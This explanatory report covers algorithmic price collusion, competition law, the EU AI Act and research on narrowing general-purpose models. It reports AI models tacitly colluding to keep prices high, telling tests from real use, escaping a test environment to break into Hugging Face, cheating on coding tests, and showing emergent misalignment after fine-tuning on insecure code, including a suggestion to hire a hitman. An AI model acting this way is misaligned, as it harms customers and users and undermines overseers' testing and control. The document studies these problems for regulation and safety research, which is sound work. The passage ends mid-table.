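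Margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern fits weaker competition well, but the researchers could not inspect the software and so could not show that it had learned to punish price cuts.

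### Language models as price setters

Large language models weaken the objection about time, because they need no special training to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used the same market as Calvano's team but gave each seller a copy of GPT-4. In each period the model received the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or that its competitor was a computer.

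The researchers ran the market 42 times for 300 periods, using two versions of the instructions. One version stressed profitability, and the other stated that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both. Profits were close to monopoly level under the first version, while the average profit under the second corresponds to a Δ of about 0.55. A merchant choosing between the two versions would have had no reason to expect one to cost customers more.

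To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set higher prices on average, while sentences about undercutting led it to set lower ones. The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning experiments. When one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut by only about 1 cent in the next period under the first set of instructions, and by much less under the second.

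In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the first instructions, using GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The models still priced above the competitive level, averaging 1.79 in a market where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. These models could communicate only through prices, but the researchers cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

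Real sellers differ from each other more than two copies of one model do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" sellers to consider profits over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
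| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One model against a Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences between sellers helped customers in most cases, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow. Keppo and colleagues suggest that governments should encourage variety in pricing algorithms. This is reasonable, but a regulator would have to know which differences matter, and two sellers using different companies' models may still behave much like two copies of the same model.

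The newest results, from October 2026, suggest that how a seller connects the model matters as much as which model it chooses. When Bichler and colleagues gave language models a full history of both sellers' prices and asked for one price each period, prices stayed high even though customers always chose the cheapest seller. Two models moved towards competition when each instead received a summary of its own past profits and, every 25 periods, produced a set of probabilities for choosing among prices. When the two models had different set-ups, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly charged slightly less, and both prices stayed above cost. An audit of only the model and its instructions would miss these differences in set-up.

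### Why competition law has difficulty

In the United States and Europe, whether coordinated pricing is illegal depends mainly on whether the firms agreed to it. Two petrol station owners commit an offence if they arrange by telephone to charge the same price, but generally not if each watches the other's sign and independently decides not to start a price war, even though drivers pay the same high price either way. The law allows this second kind of coordination partly because people find it difficult without talking, and partly because it is hard to say what a court should order the owners to do instead.

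Learning programs weaken the first reason. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) defines algorithmic collusion as programs learning collusive pricing rules without human intervention, oversight or even knowledge. There may then be no message to find and no person who intended the result. Asking the program is no help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

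US prosecutors have begun to treat a company's ignorance of what its software does as a compliance failure. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust cases, told a conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This puts pressure on companies to understand their software, but prosecutors must still prove an agreement.

### Limits on data: RealPage and the states

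The largest American case concerned a more familiar kind of coordination. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. ProPublica reported in 2022 that the company was helping landlords set rents in a way that could resemble a cartel. The Justice Department later sued, alleging that competing landlords had given RealPage private data, which it used to align their rents. Prosecutors could cite human conduct in this case because landlords had chosen to share the data.

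RealPage agreed in November 2025 to a settlement with no financial penalty, and a federal court in North Carolina approved it in May 2026. According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents and stop training its models on leases still in force. It also may not use geographic models narrower than a state, according to Real Estate News's *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). RealPage must remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

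These terms are practical because a monitor can check which data go into a program far more easily than what the program has learned from them. They also restrict the software's training, inputs and outputs, so RealPage cannot comply by fixing only one. But the law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on mostly as before. Under a later Department of Justice document on the rental cases, any asking rent that a landlord would tell a prospective tenant is public, so software can still follow competitors' advertised prices.

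Keppo and colleagues argue that their result on unequal data supports the government's case against RealPage. The support is limited, because the experiment reduced only one seller's access to its rival's past prices, which many shops publish. The settlement is a good remedy for the exchange of private data but probably a poor one for learned collusion, because the programs in the experiments needed only advertised prices to collude.

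New York and California have gone further. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars residential landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several landlords, whether or not the data are public. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries and prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm", one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices, and it makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive an early motion to dismiss. However, two shops that independently bought different programs would probably fall outside the California law, even if the programs had learned to keep prices high.

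A stricter rule could forbid pricing software from using competitors' prices at all. Calvano's programs lost most of their extra profit without a memory of past prices, so the rule might well work. But it would also prevent a shop's software from matching a competitor's discount, which is one of the main ways competition lowers prices. The ban would also be incomplete, because a shop whose sales suddenly fall can often guess that a competitor has cut its price.

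### Testing the program

Regulators could instead examine how a program behaves. Calvano and colleagues point out that an agency can demand a company's pricing program and run it in a simulated version of the industry, which is impossible with a human manager. The agency could force a rival's price down for one period and observe how the program responds. Matching the cut would look like ordinary competition, but going below it and then returning to the old high price would be evidence that the program was punishing the rival.

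Choosing the rival for the test is difficult because the result can depend on it. DeepSeek's prices were 22% above the competitive level against another patient copy but only 8% above it against a Q-learning program that kept learning. A company's program could therefore pass a test against one rival and still keep prices high against the competitor it actually faces. The agency would need programs from several sellers in the same market, along with their instructions, the data they receive and how often they change prices. It would also have to repeat the test after significant updates. Language models are harder to test because some now distinguish tests from real use.

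Testing also needs a legal standard. A court would have to decide how much punishment is too much, and whether a seller is liable for a response that appears only against certain competitors. Without that standard, a test could show that a program keeps prices high but not that anyone broke the law.

### Judging the prices themselves

High prices harm customers however they come about, so an agency could examine the prices and ignore the program that set them. This approach works equally well for written rules, Q-learning and language models. But the agency would have to estimate the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand that it cannot observe directly.

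Estimates of the competitive price are sensitive to the seller's costs. In the simulated market used by Fish's team, GPT-5.2's average price of 1.79 was far above the competitive level because each unit cost 1.00 to supply. If the unit cost had been about 1.37, the competitive price would have been 1.79. An agency that relied on the seller's own cost figures could easily be misled, and one that underestimated those costs could punish an honest seller.

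An agency can reduce this problem by comparing sellers that have local competitors with sellers that have none. Assad and colleagues did this for petrol stations, looking at how margins changed when the last seller in a local market adopted pricing software. The comparison helps because fuel costs affect both groups alike. German petrol stations must report price changes to the national competition authority almost immediately, so the necessary data already exist there. A suspicious pattern could then justify the more expensive step of testing the programs.

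Some authorities can also act on such evidence without proving an agreement. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes if features of it harm competition, even when no company has broken the law. It could, for example, require sellers to change prices less often or to stop using a particular kind of software. This power suits unplanned collusion better than prosecution does, but an investigation normally takes more than a year, and pricing software can change many times before it ends.

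## The EU AI Act: stated purposes and general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers learned models in almost every industry, whereas a competition authority investigates pricing software one market at a time. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and, under a separate scheme, general-purpose models by their capabilities.

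The first scheme sorts systems mainly by intended purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and reading employees' emotions. The scheme also places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Most other systems face few duties or none. The second scheme applies to companies that make general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only uses, and Parliament and the member states added the chapter on models during negotiations.

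### Four definitions

The legal definitions are in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the law. In shortened form, the four that matter most here are:

- **AI system:** a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
- **Intended purpose:** the use for which the provider intends the system, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.
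- **General-purpose AI model:** a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products.
- **Substantial modification:** a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

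The key word in the first definition is "infers". A recital (an explanatory note at the front of the law) in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act therefore covers a learned system that reads invoices but not a payroll program. The definition includes both locked and adaptive models, because a system "may" adapt but need not. It also includes some software that reasons from facts encoded by experts, so it extends slightly beyond learned models.

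The same recital states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. For example, a hiring tool meant to find good employees may have learned to find people who resemble past employees. The Act still classifies the tool by what its maker has written about it.

### Duties on high-risk uses

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or its purpose may be among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

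The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. It must identify and reduce the foreseeable risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. It must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's answer. Adding a human reviewer does not release the provider from these duties. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

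The provider must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act sets no figure, because one that suits a hiring tool would not suit a machine that controls a water supply. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the "conformity assessment" itself, so no outside reviewer examines the evidence before sale, unlike with a medical device, where FDA staff do.

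Makers of systems that keep learning must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Suppose a hiring tool learns from recruiters' decisions, and recruiters see only the applicants it has shortlisted. Two groups of applicants are equally good, but the first version shortlists 55 people from one group and 45 from the other. The next version learns from that skewed sample. If each retraining multiplies the ratio between the groups by another 55/45, the split reaches 69 to 31 after three retrainings. One remedy is to show recruiters a few applicants picked at random, so that the data include people the tool would have rejected.

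### When a change makes a new system

A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, however, the Act does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. This exception is the Act's counterpart to the FDA's change control plans.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies these rules to an example hiring system. CERRE is a think tank, and the paper's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which have an interest in light rules on updates. A retailer buys a system that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature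 that analyses video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification, because the purpose, data and functions have changed. The retailer would become the provider and take over the provider's duties.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the cut-off score through the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the general-purpose model with a newer one. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets an interview without changing any code. Replacing the model could change every ranking, even though the product keeps the same name and instructions.

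A vendor whose first assessment covered every kind of job and several kinds of retraining can change its tool more later without reassessing it, but it also has more to test at the start. CERRE would leave routine updates outside the regime. As a possible safeguard, it suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. That check seems worthwhile, since otherwise a provider could replace a system piece by piece without ever reassessing it.

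Even a planned update to one system can make another work less well. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on data from newer patients, as its update plan allows. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Assessing each product separately would miss the problem.

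### Duties on the makers of general-purpose models

The second scheme has two tiers. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the relevant articles as amended in July 2026, lists the duties in each. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that want to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Makers who open-source a model and publish its weights and certain other information are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

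Systemic risk is a risk specific to the most capable models that could have a large effect on the EU market, public health, security, rights or society and spread through the many products built on them. Makers of such models must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks, including their sources;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
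- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

None of these duties requires the maker to know what its customers will do, which is the scheme's main advantage for a model that serves thousands of purposes. The drawback is that the maker assesses dangers in general and may never examine, for example, how the model ranks applicants for a warehouse job.

### The compute threshold

Regulators need some way to decide which models belong in the upper tier. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have sufficiently high capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums that computers perform. A common estimate for a language model is

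training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter as the data pass forward through it. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Against 10^25 |
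|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Just above |
| 400 billion, of which 40 billion work on each token | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | Below |

The third model is the same size as the first but was trained on more text. The fourth has as many parameters as the second but uses only a tenth of them at a time, a common design that saves computing power. The formula covers only the initial training on text, so a company that then trains its model at length by trial and error must add those operations to the total.

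A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when they cannot yet test the model's capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Training compute predicts these less well than it used to. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's skill with far fewer operations. Many recent models also improve their answers by doing more computation when they are used, which a measure of training compute leaves out. The largest training runs now exceed the threshold many times over, so it does little to distinguish the most dangerous model from other large ones.

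Because the threshold can misclassify models, the maker of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can place a model below it in the upper tier. The Commission can also change the threshold.

### Risk factors beyond compute

When the Commission considers an individual model for the upper tier, it must take account of seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

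- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or a stand-in such as its cost;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access;
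- the number of registered end users.

The first three criteria measure how much went into the model, and the last two measure how widely a fault would spread. Only the fifth deals directly with what the model can do, and none covers what it tends to do. Two equally capable models with the same number of users would look the same under Annex XIII even if one of them regularly deceived its users.

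The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills this gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security, which is for makers of models with systemic risk, groups the sources of that risk under three headings:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Hacking, helping to make biological weapons, deceiving people, planning over long periods, automating AI research |
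| Propensities | Inventing facts, discriminating, acting against users' intentions, resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other models |
| Affordances and other conditions | Access to tools or infrastructure, little human oversight, many users, weak security, ease of removing safeguards |

The distinction has practical uses. If a model can write attack software but has no internet access, its maker can keep it offline. If it has internet access and tends to ignore instructions, more training or closer monitoring may help. Propensities are the hardest of the three to establish, because some models can tell when they are being tested.

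*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis et al., 2024) provides a longer catalogue of technical, operational and social sources of risk at each stage from development to deployment, and measures for managing them. Some entries concern the evidence about a model rather than the model itself. For example, if test questions have leaked into the training data, a good score may reflect memory instead of skill. The catalogue helps a company avoid overlooking risks, but it doesn't estimate how probable or severe each one is.

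The Code is voluntary. A maker can use it to demonstrate compliance, but if it doesn't follow the Code, it must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that makers must assign under the Code: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. Without these roles, a safety team could find a serious fault and have nobody with the authority to delay a release.

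### From a general model to a hiring product

Suppose a large company makes the second model in the table, with 400 billion parameters, and sells access to a general assistant that runs on it. A small firm uses the assistant to build a recruiting tool. The tool sends a job description and a batch of CVs to the assistant, which returns a ranked shortlist with reasons.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who repurposes a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the provider of the resulting system. If a small firm does this with a large company's system, the small firm must manage the risks, design the human oversight and assess conformity, even though it did not train the model. The large company keeps its duties for the model but is no longer the provider of that system.

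Further training would not normally make the small firm a model maker as well. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a company takes on a model maker's duties if it modifies a model using more than a third of the computation originally used to train it. For this model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Training it further on a billion tokens of CVs would take about 2.4 × 10^21, or 5,000 times less. The high threshold is sensible because a firm that adjusts a model slightly could not repeat the original maker's safety work. But the threshold is based on computation, and a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards.

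The firm can learn a lot by testing the model. For example, it can change only the names on 1,000 CVs and check whether the rankings change. But such a test won't show which texts the model learned from, which faults its maker found and fixed, or how the next version will behave. A new version may treat particular groups differently, as D'Amour and Heller's skin-condition models did, so the firm would need to repeat its tests whenever the maker updates the model.

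Amendments adopted in July 2026 strengthened the firm's position. The original provider of a system must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. However, the provider can avoid all of these duties simply by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Another paragraph requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems, now expressly including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing what information and access they will give. That paragraph has no such exemption, and CERRE finds it unclear whether a company that has used the exemption from the first set of duties must still provide help under it.

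The position is even odder for open models. An open-source maker below the systemic-risk tier need not write documentation for companies that build on its model, yet the paragraph on written agreements applies to general-purpose models even under an open-source licence. It is hard to see how a firm that downloads the weights from a website would get such an agreement. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues more broadly that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

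The large company may also not know how its model is being used. The Act does not appear to require the small firm to tell the large company what it has built, and a company with many customers may be unable to monitor all their uses. The large company could therefore discover a fault that matters greatly for hiring without knowing whom to warn.

### A task that nobody stated

The recruiting tool is a fairly easy case because the firm decided to build it. But an employer might instead give all its staff a general assistant that can read files and send emails. If a manager asks it to review 200 applications for a warehouse job and invite the best ten people to interview, the assistant does the same work as the recruiting tool, even though nobody has described it as a hiring system.

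The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising or examples promote them. The draft also treats several agents that work together towards a hiring decision as one high-risk system, so a company cannot avoid the duties by splitting the task. On this view, purpose-based law still works, provided that regulators judge the purpose by everything the company publishes.

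CERRE is more doubtful and considers the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to systems "whose effective purpose emerges from their own autonomous behaviour", since that rule assumes that someone chose the new use. It also warns against treating employers as providers too readily. If using a system to summarise a few CVs made an employer a provider, thousands of companies would have to assess the conformity of a system they cannot inspect.

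| Situation | Who has the high-risk provider's duties |
|---|---|
| A firm builds a CV-ranking tool on a general assistant | The firm |
| A maker advertises its assistant for every office task | The maker, under the draft guidelines |
| Recruiters use an assistant to summarise and compare CVs, then rank applicants themselves | Unclear |
| A maker clearly excludes hiring, and an agent ranks applicants anyway as part of a wider task | Unclear, and possibly nobody |

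The last row shows the most serious gap. Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse, but providers of other systems have no such duty, and a maker can keep its system out of the high-risk category by convincingly excluding the misuse. The draft guidelines only partly close this gap. They also give makers a strong incentive to exclude high-risk uses. A maker whose assistant counted as high-risk in all eight areas would have to choose accuracy measures for hiring, exams, policing and much else, and no single assessment could do that well. Most makers would sensibly write a clear exclusion, after which the duties would fall on the employer or on nobody. An exclusion protects applicants only if the model refuses the task, and whether developers can reliably restrict a general model in this way is a technical question.

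Under one of the 2026 amendments, an AI system can be banned whatever its stated purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent. It also bans systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose makers lack reasonable safeguards. This is a better model for general agents than stretching the meaning of "intended", because a regulator can try to produce the result and then examine the safeguards. It would be harder to apply to hiring, because a forbidden image is recognisable, whereas ranking job applicants is lawful and harmful only when done badly.

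The Act leaves employment, discrimination and data-protection law in place, so the employer is still responsible for unlawfully rejecting any of the 200 applicants, whoever the provider is. But an applicant would have to suspect discrimination and then prove it, whereas the Act's duties are meant to uncover the fault before anyone applies.

### Harms that are hard to measure

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski objects that risk regulation works better for harms that people can measure and add up than for uncertain or contested ones. She also argues that it usually assumes the technology will be adopted and tries to correct its faults, so it rarely addresses whether anyone should use the technology at all.

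The hiring tool supports much of her objection. An employer can measure how often the tool shortlists people from different groups, but cannot directly measure how many good applicants it rejected, because the employer never sees them work. An applicant may also object to a machine judging them by a pattern that nobody can explain, even if the machine is more accurate than a recruiter. A provider could meet every numerical threshold in its own assessment without answering that complaint, because error rates don't measure it.

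Systemic risk is hard to estimate because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate, for example, how often a model will help someone make a biological weapon. The Code of Practice partly avoids this problem by asking companies to define tiers of risk mainly by what a model can do, and to decide in advance how they will respond when a model reaches each tier. A test can show that a model gives useful help with a dangerous procedure, but the company must still make the first judgement about how many people would try to use that help and how much harm is acceptable.

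Kaminski's objection is therefore a good reason to supplement risk assessment, but a weaker reason to abandon it. Bans, of which the Act contains nine, are appropriate for uses that are unacceptable at any error rate. Individual rights and lawsuits are suited to harms to particular people. Testing for measurable bias is still useful, because it can prevent many bad decisions before anyone settles what fairness requires.

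### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and rules on disclosing chatbots and deepfakes |
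| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. A company that sells a CV-ranking tool today therefore has no high-risk duties under the Act for another year. The rule that would make the company the provider is also postponed.

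Some high-risk systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off date, it may keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This is generous for software, which a company can copy without limit, and it rewards early release and discourages improvements. But a provider whose tool depends on another company's model may be unable to keep the design unchanged, and a new underlying model could well count as a significant change.

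Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the end of July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

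Outside reports matter because regulators may otherwise hear of an incident late. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

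The AI Office will also supervise many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a separate firm builds the product, as in the recruiting example, a national authority will normally be responsible. Each member state was supposed to set up a contact point for this work by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission they had done so.

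## Experiments on making a general-purpose model narrow

The maker of a general assistant can exclude hiring from its permitted uses with one sentence in a contract. Making the assistant unable to rank applicants is much harder, because it would use the same skills to compare suppliers' bids or sort customer complaints. Developers have four main ways to narrow a model, and each leaves something different inside it:

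- instructions: standing text tells the model to handle one subject and refuse the rest. The weights do not change, so every skill remains;
- further training (fine-tuning) on one task: examples of the wanted work adjust the weights. Most earlier skills remain, and behaviour on other subjects may change;
- removal: the developer takes chosen knowledge out of a finished model, or keeps it out of the training data. Everything the developer did not choose remains;
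- a small model for one task: a network trained from scratch contains only what it could learn from its own data, but one cut out of a larger model may keep other skills.

### Telling a model to refuse

The easiest way to make a general-purpose model narrow is to instruct it to serve a single purpose. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested this by giving language models 21 sets of instructions, each describing an agent with one purpose. The models were supposed to answer every request within that purpose and refuse all others. They received more than 220,000 requests, including off-topic ones reworded to get past the restriction. According to the paper's subtitle, the models "almost always" engaged with off-topic requests.

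Limits on medical advice also failed in an earlier test. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular models to comply with the FDA's guidance, but both readily gave the kind of advice that the agency reserves for authorised devices.

Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but refusals must be very reliable to support a claim that a product has only one purpose. If an assistant receives 100,000 off-topic requests a month and refuses 99% of them, it still answers 1,000.

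Training can strengthen refusals. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared instructions with several kinds of training, including circuit breaking, which disrupts a network's internal processing of unwanted requests. After testing three families of models, they concluded that developers can restrict a model to chosen topics. A coding assistant restricted in this way declines to write a poem but may still have the skill, which someone who can retrain the model may recover.

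### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Companies often fine-tune a general model on examples of one job. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that this can also change how the model behaves on other jobs, which companies might reasonably not expect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. In one example, the code copies a file and then lets every user of the computer alter the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of its answers to requests it had not seen.

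The team then asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the team discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. When a user complained about a husband, for instance, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. The fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a more capable model, gave harmful answers about 50% of the time. The team called the effect "emergent misalignment" when they first reported it in February 2025.

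Betley and colleagues used three comparisons to look for the cause. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not produce the effect. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not produce it either, and the insecure-code model still refused most such requests. In the third and most informative comparison, they kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The harmful answers largely disappeared, although the model had trained on the same code. They therefore suspect that the intent behind an answer matters, because giving users flawed code implies a willingness to harm them only if they did not ask for it.

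The effect does not require code. The team trained GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences from a model they had instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the training data left out that instruction. The resulting model also gave harmful answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples.

The 20% figure depends on the eight questions used, which the team had picked for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Even 6% is far too high for an office assistant.

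### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, each twice with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others did so once. However, Betley and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice misaligned much smaller models, at rates of up to 40%, so any size threshold may be specific to insecure code.

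The two teams disagree about whether stopping the training early would help. Betley and colleagues followed one model of 32 billion parameters. It began to learn the task before the harmful answers appeared, but its performance on the task kept improving afterwards, so they doubted that stopping early would be enough. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last copy whose alignment did not differ significantly from that of a model trained on secure code. That copy had already learned at least 90% of the task in five of the seven affected runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

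Early stopping therefore looks like an easy and useful precaution, though the model loses some skill. It does not prove that the model is safe, since a test on 720 answers can miss a small difference. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen model also behaved much like the fully trained one.

Researchers have a partial explanation of why fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior more broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning. They found a pattern associated with a "toxic persona" that strongly controlled the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that such a pattern exists before any fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding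 it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced them. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens a character that the model had already learned from its original training data, rather than teaching it to be malicious.

That explanation is not settled. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the rival theories rest on different models and data, so nobody has tested them against each other. Their benchmark scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Across eight open models and 13 training datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment had very different faults. A regulator that set a single maximum rate could therefore pass two models that need different remedies.

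### Remedies that hide the fault

Several remedies seem to work well. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Inoculation prompting adds to the training examples a statement that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. For instance, if a model might learn to cheat on coding tests during training, the developer tells it that cheating is allowed there. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat under such prompts scored about as well on alignment as models that never learned to cheat. Anthropic has used the technique in training its own models.

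*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested these remedies with questions that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, for example, some questions included an instruction to write the answer as a string in the programming language Python.

| Model and training | Harmful answers to ordinary questions | Harmful answers with a cue from training |
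|---|---|---|
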